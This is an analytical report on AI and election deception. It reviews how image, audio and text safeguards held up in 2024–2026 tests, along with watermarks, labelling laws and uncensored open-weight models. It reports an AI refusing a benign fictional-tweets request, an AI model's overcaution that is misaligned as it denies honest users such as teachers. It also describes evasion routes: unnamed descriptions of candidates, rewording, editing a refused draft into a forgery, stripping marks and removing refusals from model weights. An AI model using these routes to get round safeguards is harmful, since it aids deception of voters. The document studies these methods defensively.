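Much election deception does not require getting past a refusal. A local reporter might ask for a 600-word article about long queues at polling stations, and a novelist might ask for the life story of an invented journalist. A model should help with both. The deception begins when somebody publishes the article as news under the invented journalist's name, and either request can be made without mentioning that plan. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT for both tasks in a campaign that involved seven imaginary reporters and almost 100 fabricated stories, which OpenAI later stopped.

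A cautious model can refuse such requests, but it will also refuse some honest users. When testers asked Opus 5 to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, it declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots movement. Anthropic counts this as an improvement, but a teacher preparing a lesson on online manipulation would presumably get the same refusal. Opus 5 also complies with some requests it should refuse, and across several areas of testing these failures were concentrated in requests with a seemingly harmless purpose.

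A refusal can itself reveal information that helps with misuse. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusal to help with coordinated fake posting in such detail that the user could learn how platforms detect such posting.

A company is more likely to recognise a campaign if it looks at many requests together. For example, an account that keeps requesting daily articles for forty invented journalists stands out, because few novelists would need so many. However, an operator can hide the pattern by spreading the requests across several accounts or companies.

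## Limits on fake election images, audio and video

A request for a fake photograph usually contains more signs of possible misuse than a request for an article, because the picture has to show something recognisable, such as a candidate's face or a box of ballots. Companies that run image generators can act on these signs in four ways.

### Blocking, rewriting, cartoons and image checks

The simplest control is a filter that blocks certain prompts. Filters easily catch a politician's name, but users can describe the person instead. In 2024, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried "tall, broad, older US Republican president with thin blonde hair" in place of Donald Trump's name. Scenes without famous people are harder to block. For example, a request for ballots in a dumpster contains no word that is suspicious in itself.

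A company can also rewrite users' prompts, as OpenAI did with its image model DALL·E 3 in 2024. A language model replaced every request with its own version before passing it to the image generator, partly for safety and partly to get better pictures, and users could not switch this off. A request for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician", so the user got a picture of someone else. This kind of rewriting does not prevent fake images of ballot fraud, because prompts for them don't need to name anyone.

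The cartoon-styling rule that OpenAI introduced in October 2026 fills some of that gap, but the Gizmodo reporter Pearl easily had a cartoon turned into a photograph. Cartoons can also mislead or intimidate voters without looking real, and OpenAI says its ban on election interference covers them too.

Finally, a classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. This may catch a likeness of Trump when the prompt carefully described him without naming him. But a fake photograph of discarded ballots can look exactly like a real one, so the classifier cannot detect that the event never happened. The company therefore has to decide whether to block all such pictures, including honest illustrations. Outsiders usually can't see which control stopped a picture, so most tests measure the controls together.

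### Eighteen weeks of requests in 2024

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) is the most systematic test of these controls. To make their requests resemble real political discussion, the three Princeton researchers collected headlines from 31 reliable and unreliable news sites between May and July 2024. They then chose eight politicians: Joe Biden, the four people on the two parties' tickets, and three other Democrats who had been considered for vice president.

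The team used 25 headlines for each politician. Walz and two others had too few, so 54 of the 200 were headlines about Kamala Harris with the names swapped. GPT-4o turned each headline into a description of a photograph and then wrote a second version in slightly different words. The team sent the 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November, making 7,200 requests to each company.

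OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. OpenAI and Stability AI reached similar totals in very different ways. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, then blocked about 64% of prompts from two weeks before the election until two weeks after it. Those four weeks account for about 95% of its blocks, so the 14.8% average does not reflect its rate in any single week.

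During the strict period, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's moderation policy that explains this. The timing suggests a deliberate precaution for the election, but it came late, since anyone could have made a picture of Harris in September and saved it for November. The company must also have refused a lot of harmless requests, because many of the prompts described ordinary politics, such as a speech at a party dinner.

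OpenAI blocked between 15% and 20% of the prompts in most weeks, with no clear change as the election approached. It also rewrote every prompt it did not block, which made its protection against fakes of named politicians much stronger than blocking alone. Every original prompt named a politician, but only about 1% still did after rewriting. In most of those cases, the rewriting model had treated "Vance" as a first name. The last column of the table combines the two controls.

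| Company | Requests blocked | Requests that reached the generator with a politician's name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17.0% | about 0.8% |
| Stability AI | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| StarryAI | 0% | 100% |

The researchers recorded blocks and rewritten prompts but did not score the pictures. Some requests that kept a name may have produced poor likenesses, and a description without a name may occasionally have produced a good one. The researchers also tested each generator through its developer interface, and the companies' consumer apps may have behaved differently.

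The study used the same prompts throughout, but the filters handled them inconsistently. Only three prompts failed every week: one at OpenAI, about Harris staging a coup against Biden, and two at Stability AI. Of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. When it blocked at least one of a headline's two wordings, it blocked both only about a quarter of the time, compared with 96% at Stability AI. Users blocked by OpenAI could therefore often get a picture by changing a few words or trying again the next week, though rewriting would probably have removed the politician's name.

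The two companies also disagreed about what to block. Of the requests that at least one of them blocked, both blocked only about 10%. If each company had blocked requests at random at its actual rate, that share would have been about 9%. OpenAI's rewriting of requests may explain part of the disagreement, since it could make a request acceptable where Stability AI would have had to block it.

### The 2024 tests by campaigners and journalists

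Someone planning a deception would ask for worse images than headlines suggest, though headlines are a reasonable guide to what people discuss. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested 40 prompts for deceptive images. Half described Trump or Biden in a compromising situation, such as in a jail cell or a hospital bed, and the other half described fraud or intimidation at the polls. In February 2024 its researchers sent each prompt to four generators as written, then made up to five reworded attempts. They counted a failure if any attempt produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading.

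| Generator | Voting scenes | Candidates | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 55% | 0% | 28% |

Safeguards failed in 41% of the 160 runs across the four tools. Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every fake image of a candidate but failed to block most of the voting scenes, as one would expect of safeguards that relied on recognising famous people.

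DreamStudio's fairly low rate of convincing fakes is weak evidence of effective safeguards. It rarely refused a request, but its images were often too poor for the researchers to count as convincing. A better image model with the same rules would have had a higher rate.

ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic picture from any prompt as first written, so its safeguards failed only on reworded prompts. If each rewording had an independent 15% chance of succeeding, five attempts would give about a 55% chance of at least one success, which is the rate the researchers found for voting scenes. The result therefore depends on how many rewordings the testers try and what they count as disinformation, as well as on the filter. Their list included hundreds of people waiting to vote and a polling place with a "CLOSED" sign, both of which a newspaper might want for an honest article.

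In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X added an image generator to its chatbot Grok. According to Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024), Grok produced images of ballot drop boxes being stuffed and of Harris and Trump holding guns, though garbled text and unnatural lighting still showed that its images were fake. Within a week of the launch, Brewster and Rubinson had tried 20 prompts based on false stories that NewsGuard tracks (*Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, 2024). Grok produced a usable fake for 16 of them, Midjourney for nine and DALL·E 3 for two.

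Only about a third of those prompts concerned elections or American candidates. Others asked for blue dye in the Seine or nuclear waste in Ukraine. The sample is also small. Even if the prompts had been chosen at random, two failures in 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The gap between Grok and DALL·E 3 is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the percentages are poor estimates of how well either blocked election fakes.

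The tests are more useful for tracking how Midjourney changed. In February it produced misleading pictures of candidates in 65% of runs. In March it announced a block on images of Biden and Trump, and in August it declined every prompt that named Biden, Trump or Harris. But Brewster and Rubinson used plain prompts. In a second 2024 investigation, which Greene and colleagues cite, the Center for Countering Digital Hate still got misleading images of Biden and Trump from Midjourney in roughly half of its tests.

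Providers did not always keep their promises about what their image generators would refuse to draw. In January 2024, OpenAI said DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch investigated image generators before that year's European elections and found that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had recently announced.

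Three teams tested DALL·E 3 between February and November 2024 and got very different results. It stopped 90% of the requests in NewsGuard's test and about 72% in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's, where researchers kept trying. In the Princeton study, OpenAI blocked only 17% of the prompts, but most of the prompts called for no refusal, and OpenAI removed the politician's name from nearly all those it didn't block. This rewriting made it the most protective company in that study, so the 17% figure alone understates its safeguards.

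### The Brennan Center's tests of 2026

By 2026 image generators had improved so much that the poor quality of fakes no longer offered much protection. Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that the lettering in fake pictures had become very convincing, though a couple of years earlier it might have exposed them. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the testers had not asked for.

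The Brennan Center's team based its requests on familiar false stories about American elections. According to Ahmed, every tool the team tested in the first round produced convincing fakes. One showed a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. A third was a federal memo, on apparently official letterhead, reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden and Harris (2026) likewise concluded in *The Second AI Election* that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models.

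Safeguards could vary even within a single product. The testers asked ChatGPT for a Department of Homeland Security document that seemed to reveal election fraud. The slower version, which reasons before it answers, declined and offered a harmless substitute from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fiction. The testers then gave the substitute to the fast version, which removed the mark and restored the real department's name within a second or so. Those two small edits were enough to turn the slower version's draft into the requested forgery.

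The team ran its image prompts again in October. OpenAI had closed this gap. The fast version now drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slow one refused to draw it. ChatGPT also drew cartoons for the ballot-fraud prompts. Safeguards at two other companies had weakened. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

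The evidence for these three changes varies in strength. OpenAI announced its new rule and the testers saw its effect consistently, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Google's missing watermark also looks like a deliberate product change, but it makes a fake harder to recognise and does not make Gemini more likely to draw one. For Meta, Ahmed describes a single document. The Princeton study found that OpenAI's filters often blocked a prompt one week and let it through another. If Meta's filters are similar, one refusal in April and one success in October could be due to chance.

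Ahmed and Doyle's headline for the October results, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, overstates mixed findings. Making convincing fakes became easier with two of the six tools and harder with one.

Google announced in September that it was adding protections against misleading election images (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). The Brennan Center's October results show no sign of them, and Gemini even put back ballots that Runway had removed from a picture. But a week before the vote, Gemini refused Pearl's request to depict ballot fraud in Duluth. Google may still have been introducing the new limits when the Brennan Center ran its tests, or they may apply to only some requests.

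### Why two October tests of OpenAI disagree

Less than a week after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI's cartoons, NewsGuard reported that the company's new image generator had produced false, disparaging pictures of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Their results could differ so much because the two groups tested on different dates, used different model versions or asked for different things.

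The dates do not explain the difference between the two tests' results well. OpenAI announced the cartoon rule on 20 October, the Brennan Center published its results on 22 October, and NewsGuard had published its report by 28 October. If the rule had covered NewsGuard's requests, the later test should have found fewer realistic fakes. NewsGuard could have run its prompts before the rule took effect, but then its results would not be evidence about the rule.

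A new version of the model may partly explain the conflict, since OpenAI releases them quickly. But it cannot have removed the cartoon rule, because Pearl's request for a picture of ballot fraud still produced a cartoon at about the time NewsGuard published. To explain the conflict, a new version would have to have loosened the treatment of candidates without changing that of voting scenes.

The Brennan Center and NewsGuard reached different conclusions about the same product in the same week, but they could both be right. The best explanation is that their findings concern different kinds of requests. OpenAI's rule covers images that depict election interference or may discourage people from voting. The improvement the Brennan Center described concerns prompts about election fraud, which the rule plainly covers, whereas NewsGuard asked for false claims about candidates, which the rule does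 not mention. For example, a fake picture of a candidate taking a bribe falls outside the rule, even if it loses the candidate votes.

Later evidence supports this reading. In early December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. These fakes also attack politicians and don't concern the act of voting.

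OpenAI's weakness appears to have shifted since 2024 from voting scenes to fakes of candidates. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 test, ChatGPT Plus blocked every fake of a candidate but failed to block 55% of the voting scenes. Tests from late 2026 suggest that it handled voting scenes much better by then, but that fakes of candidates were easy to get. Different groups ran and scored the tests, so the percentages are not comparable, though scoring differences alone are unlikely to explain a change this large. Settling the question would require running both groups' prompts on the same version on the same day and scoring all the images by one standard.

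### Audio and video

Researchers have tested fake audio and video much less than images. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, February 2026) reported NewsGuard's test of three voice assistants. When asked for realistic, radio-style audio of false claims, ChatGPT Voice produced it 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

NewsGuard's test did not measure whether ElevenLabs' tools against clones of candidates' voices work, because the assistants it tested spoke in their own voices. The claims in the test were also not limited to elections. Anyone can read a false script aloud, so the assistants added convenience and a professional sound but no false evidence. A cloned voice is more dangerous because it seems to prove that a candidate said something.

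The image controls also transfer unevenly to video and audio. A video company can refuse a prompt, remove a name or use a cartoon style, much as an image company can. For speech, the only obvious equivalent of a cartoon, which keeps the message but removes the realism, is a voice that clearly sounds artificial. Generated speech may be easier to check, at least for famous people, because a company can compare it with a list of protected voices. A county election clerk is unlikely to be on such a list, yet a clone of the clerk's voice announcing that a polling place has closed could mislead local voters.

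The Brennan Center's fakes also included video and audio. This shows that the safeguards for these formats can fail, but not how they compare with the safeguards for images.

### From failed tests to real use

Tests by advocacy groups are good at showing that a safeguard can fail. A single convincing picture of ballots in a dumpster proves that the generator can make one, however the testers chose their prompts. Repeated tests can also reveal when a company tightens or loosens a safeguard. But advocacy groups' tests are much weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, because the testers look for weak points and may try several times.

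Tests of how often image generators comply with harmful requests also don't measure how many people want fake election pictures. If one generator complies with 80% of a thousand harmful requests and another complies with 10% of a million, the first produces 800 fakes and the second 100,000, even though the second has a much better safeguard. To find out which generator causes more trouble, researchers would need usage figures and a count of the fakes people post.

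Testers also have a stake in the results. A campaign group gets more attention from a high failure rate, and NewsGuard sells AI companies services meant to keep false claims out of their products. AI companies that design their own tests have an incentive to find low failure rates. The prompts and scoring on both sides therefore need close scrutiny, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate makes fairly easy by publishing its full list of prompts.

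The Center for Countering Digital Hate also looked for real use in Midjourney's public stream of requests. It found people asking for realistic pictures of Trump's arrest and of Biden handing Israel's prime minister a million dollars. These requests show that some demand existed, but four examples are too few to estimate how much, and they may have been jokes.

The group also found that the number of fact-checking notes on X mentioning AI images grew by an average of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. Steady growth at that rate would multiply the number about 22,000-fold in a year, so the average probably reflects a few large jumps from very small monthly counts. The number of notes also depends on how many volunteers write them. One fake image of Trump at a cookout received up to 369,500 views in a post without a note. Such pictures can spread, but view counts don't measure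 their effect on votes.

OpenAI has much better data on how often people request images of politicians. It says ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 such requests in the month before the 2024 election, or roughly 8,000 a day. Those rejections did not necessarily prevent 250,000 deepfakes.

The total of 250,000 rejections mixes harmless requests with deceptive ones, and it counts requests rather than people, so one frustrated person can add twenty. It also doesn't show what share of requests the system blocked. Rejecting 250,000 requests would be impressive if there had been 260,000 in all, but much less so if the system had let through two million others. The total also includes rejections of users who reworded the request and got the picture on the second attempt.

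The figure may also understate OpenAI's protection. In the Princeton test, OpenAI rewrote nearly five requests for every one it blocked. If ChatGPT worked similarly and the company counted only outright rejections, the figure omits many more users who asked for a politician and got an image of someone else.

OpenAI could answer several of these questions from its own records. It could publish the number of accounts behind the rejections, the share of those accounts that obtained a similar picture within the next hour, and an assessment of users' intent in a random sample of the requests. Even a rough count of successful second attempts would be more informative about the safeguard than the total number of rejections.

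## Labels and hidden marks on AI-made content

When an image generator produces a convincing fake, a mark in the file can still reduce the harm, but only if somebody reads the mark and viewers then trust the picture less.

### How signed metadata works

To create provenance metadata under the C2PA standard, the generator's software writes a record that can name the tool that made the picture and list later edits. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It signs the record and the hash with the company's secret key and attaches the result to the file.

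To verify the file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It tests the signature with the company's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It also checks the signer against a list of trusted certificates, a step that *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes. If all three checks pass, the company signed the record and nobody has changed the picture since.

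Such a record is very hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out. Social media platforms can also lose the record when they compress an upload.

### How a hidden watermark works

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. After the generator finishes a picture, a second neural network, the encoder, makes small changes that people should not notice. A matching network, the decoder, can later estimate whether a picture contains those changes without needing the original picture or the user's prompt. The watermark can also carry a small amount of data.

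Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image model, including another company's. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon were the only companies known to use invisible watermarks in September 2025. OpenAI has since joined them. It explains that metadata can hold more information, while the watermark can survive a screenshot.

Watermark designers have to compromise. Stronger changes to the picture survive more editing but are easier to see, and storing more data makes the watermark harder to read reliably. Gowal and colleagues wanted SynthID to withstand everyday changes such as compression. They consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible, so they tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

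An attacker may want to add a watermark instead of removing one. Someone who copied SynthID's pattern onto a genuine photograph of misconduct at a polling station could make the photograph look fake.

### False alarms and missed marks

A watermark decoder can flag an unmarked picture as marked (a false positive) or miss the mark in a marked one (a false negative). Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking methods by setting each one to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and measuring how many marks it missed after various edits to the pictures.

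How much a flag means also depends on how common marked pictures are. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures with a decoder that has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and misses 5% of marks. The 5% and the numbers of marked pictures in the table are invented.

| Result | If 100,000 pictures are marked | If 1,000 pictures are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pictures found | 95,000 | 950 |
| Marked pictures missed | 5,000 | 50 |
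| Unmarked pictures flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 0.9% | 51% |

The decoder is equally accurate in both columns, but when marks are rare, more than half of its flags are wrong. A platform that scans every upload therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate than a fact-checker who examines one suspicious picture. The platform can raise the score at which it counts a picture as marked, but it will then miss more marks. Signed metadata largely avoids such false alarms, because a valid signature is extremely unlikely to appear by chance.

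### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a locked polling station, then posts it on Instagram. A label can prevent deception only if five things happen:

1. The generator marks the picture.
2. The file keeps the mark while the user edits, saves and uploads it.
3. The platform looks for the mark and recognises it.
4. The platform shows a label, and the viewer notices it.
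5. The label makes the viewer less likely to believe the picture.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they check uploaded files for marks. Pinterest says it also uses classifiers to find AI-made pictures without obvious marks.

The most thorough recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), found large gaps between these policies and what users see on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The team collected 10,722 posts by searching for keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and experts studied 500 of them closely. The team also made content with ten popular AI tools and uploaded it to all four platforms.

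Rijsbosch and colleagues also summarise two earlier audits. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics looked at AI-made posts in the top search results for common hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, uploaded output from Meta, Google and OpenAI models to five platforms and published its results in 2026.

| Audit | What it checked | Share labelled |
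|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | AI-made posts in search results | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator | Test uploads from three companies' models | About 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Test uploads that carried standard marks | 61% across four platforms |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Deepfakes that experts found among real posts | 33% across four platforms |

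The first row includes labels and hashtags that users added, while the other rows count only labels added by the platforms. The 61% is the best measure of the platforms' own performance because every file in that test already had a mark when it was uploaded. The platforms failed to label the other 39%, which they could in principle have recognised.

The 33% combines several kinds of failure. Some of the deepfakes may have come from tools that add no marks, and others may have lost their marks before upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues also counted realistic fakes made with ordinary editing software or taken from video games, which no AI company could have marked. Their experts could count only the fakes they recognised, so the most convincing ones may be missing from the sample. The result still matters for viewers, because the deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

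Platforms seem to be improving. A briefing for the British Parliament in January 2026 reported that X had no specific measures for labelling AI content apart from notes written by users, but by that summer X was applying labels automatically. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that the share of labels applied by platforms rather than users was higher than in earlier audits. The rise from Indicator's figures to 61% is weaker evidence of progress, because the two teams tested different tools and platforms.

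A label on one platform may not help people elsewhere. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly remove the hidden marks after upload, so if someone downloads a picture and reposts it on another site, that site may have no mark to detect. Viewers can also miss the label on the original platform. In 2025, AI Forensics found that Instagram's labels did not appear on the web version of the site.

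### What labels do to belief and sharing

Experiments on AI labels have produced mixed results. According to the research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, labels can help people recognise AI-made content and can help counter misinformation. But they do not remove all of a fake's influence, and people often misunderstand them. Some labels describe how a picture was made, and others warn that it may mislead. A viewer who takes "made with AI" to mean "false" may reject a true claim illustrated with an AI-made picture, and some of the studies found lower belief in such claims.

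Several studies found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. Viewers may reason that the platform would have labelled a picture if it were fake. Because AI content is labelled so inconsistently, this side effect could cancel the benefit of labelling.

A platform that labels only a few fakes may be worse than one that labels none, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Suppose, using invented belief figures, that people would believe 50% of fakes if there were no labels, and that a label cuts this to 30%. If a platform labels 33% of fakes, the share in the 2026 audit, and belief in the rest stays at 50%, average belief falls to 43.4%. But if belief in the unlabeled fakes rises to 60%, the average is 50.1%, about the same as with no labels. The same side effect would do much less damage if the platform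 labeled more of the fakes.

Labels may also affect how far a picture spreads. Some studies report that people engage less with content labelled as AI-made. That helps when the content is deceptive, but it also gives honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI on platforms that rely on users to label their own posts.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California lawmakers have tried to strengthen labelling at several points between the generator and the viewer. The AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, was originally due to apply from January 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers that begin later. A further amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026.

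Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Before the amendment, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Companies have two main duties:

- They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially alter. It must identify the company, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as technically feasible, it must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.
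- They must offer a free tool that lets people check whether the company's own system made or altered a piece of content. Users must be able to upload a file or give a link.

California's law does not require a visible label. The original Act made companies offer users the option of one, but SB 1000 removed that duty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. State senator Becker, who wrote the bill, warned that visible labels can imply that everything without one is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Researchers have found this side effect in experiments. But without a visible label, viewers depend on a platform or a checking tool to read the hidden mark.

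From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to detect marks that follow widely adopted standards and show users what they find. They must also not knowingly strip these marks where keeping them is technically feasible. These rules address two of the main failures found in the 2026 audit. Sites that host generators for download must not knowingly offer any that do not add the required disclosures.

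The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That could ruin a small developer but is little money for Google or OpenAI, so the largest companies may comply more to avoid bad publicity than to avoid fines.

### Chatbots as detectors

A voter who doubts a picture may ask a chatbot about it. In its 2026 study, the Brennan Center asked popular chatbots whether its fake images, audio and video were authentic. Ahmed reports that most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. The team tested them again after California's Act took effect, and the chatbots still failed to spot AI-made images.

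A chatbot can judge whether a picture is AI-made by its appearance or by running software that reads marks. Judging by appearance works less well as generators improve. But most chatbots don't check for the marks, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). The chatbots' poor test results are therefore weak evidence against the marks, which may have been intact in the files.

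The result also does not show that the companies broke the law. The Act requires a company to provide a checking tool, which can be a separate website, but does not require its chatbot to use the tool when someone asks about a picture. OpenAI, for example, offers a public site that looks for C2PA metadata and for SynthID watermarks from its own products. Gemini can identify SynthID watermarks in files users upload to the chatbot, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026).

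Much of this problem looks fairly easy to fix. The Act already requires companies to let people use their checking tools through other software, so a company could have its chatbot run the tool before it answers. That would prevent most cases of a chatbot failing to recognise its own pictures. Recognising other companies' pictures is harder, because the law only requires each tool to identify its own company's output. A chatbot would have to run several tools. If none found a mark, it should say that it can't tell, because wrongly calling a fake authentic could do more harm than giving no answer.

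### The EU's labelling duties

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). The marks must be machine-readable, but the law does not prescribe a technique. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

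Since 2 August, professional users who publish a deepfake have had a separate duty to disclose visibly that it is AI-made. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, an exemption that could cover much of what appears on social media. A private citizen who posts a fake photograph of ballot fraud may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to label it.

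Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, places a looser obligation on the largest platforms. They must reduce risks to elections, and the law lists deepfake labels as one possible measure. Under EU guidance, platforms are expected to use labels, but they can argue that they have chosen other reasonable measures.

The EU published a voluntary code in June 2026 to help companies comply with the AI Act (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). The European Commission listed 266 signatories by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Grok's developer, xAI, was not on the list, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs.

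It is too early to measure what the EU rules have achieved. Rijsbosch and colleagues did their audit at about the time the first duties began, when older generators still had months to comply. Repeating the uploads in 2027 would give a useful comparison. But California's platform rules will also apply by then, so researchers may struggle to separate the effects of the two laws.

### What a missing mark means

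Some AI generators do not mark their output, and users can remove the marks that others add. The absence of a mark therefore does not prove that a picture is real.

A clean result, in which the decoder finds no mark, can be weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 100,000 marked pictures in a million, another 100,000 come from AI tools that add no marks. AI-made pictures are then 20% of the total. The decoder leaves 904,100 pictures unflagged, of which 104,900 are AI-made, so a clean result lowers the chance that a randomly chosen picture is AI-made only from 20% to 11.6%. It is even weaker evidence for a suspicious picture of election fraud, because anyone who plans a deception has a reason to choose a tool without marks or to remove them. Bernard notes that OpenAI says in its own guide to its checking tool that a determined bad actor can strip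 the marks.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. PolitiFact could trace the fake "California voter" because the picture's maker had left Google's marks in place. Fact-checkers will catch careless forgers this way more often than careful ones, so a list of such successes makes marks look more effective than they are.

If most genuine photographs carried a hidden record of their origin, a photograph without one would deserve more suspicion. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to embed a record of the device and time by default, as far as technically feasible. But older phones will stay in use for years, and screenshots can remove a camera's metadata as easily as an AI generator's. A witness who photographs intimidation at a polling station may also remove the record to avoid being identified.

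## Switching to unprotected models and older tools

A forger can avoid refusals and marks by choosing a tool that has neither. Someone blocked by one AI company can try a less restrictive one, run an open-weight model privately, or use ordinary editing and human labour. The share of blocked users who succeed in one of these ways is the switching rate, d, in the formula for harm avoided.

The easiest way around a model's safeguards is usually to switch to another company's model, which may require only a new account. Grok, for instance, wrote prompts for election fakes when most chatbots refused. Older methods take more work but can be very effective. In October 2023, a fake American news site claimed that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. The site cited a video interview with a supposed former employee, but a 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted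 by the Sun Journal, found that the interviewee was a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg.

### How developers lose control of open-weight models

When people use ChatGPT, their requests go to OpenAI's computers, where the company can check them, close accounts and change its filters quickly. An open-weight model is a file that people can download and run without connecting to the developer's computers, so the developer can't see their requests or fix a weakness in copies they already have. A licence may forbid election deception, but the developer will rarely learn when someone breaks it.

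Refusal training exists only in a model's parameter values, which anyone with the model file can change. Data filtering is harder to undo. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose refusals people had deliberately weakened or removed. It also counts 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. One account that had published 936 of the copies later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that further copies survive elsewhere.

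Removing a model's safeguards has also become easier. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after an automated tool appeared. The alterations do not always work. In an earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

These figures measure the supply of models, not how many people use them or for what. An AI classifier sorted the candidates without human review, and some entries may be near-duplicates. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on such models and classed a quarter as openly malicious, a category that includes hacking, fraud and malware. It did not count election deception separately.

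### How far open-weight models trail

A blocked user who switches to an open-weight model gets a less capable model, but by most estimates the best ones are less than a year behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap averaged four months from January 2026 to about the middle of that year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts the gap at 3.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The larger figure may be more realistic, because developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident.

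Evidence from the autumn fits the shorter estimates, at least for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, roughly matched an Anthropic model from June in AISI's tests.

A delay of four to ten months helps if a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could. It helps much less against election propaganda, because models from several years ago were already good enough to produce it.

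### How CopyCop came to run its own model

The best-documented example is CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, which runs fake news sites and spreads invented stories about Western politicians. Over about a year, its operators moved from copying articles by hand to using a commercial AI model, and then to running one on their own server.

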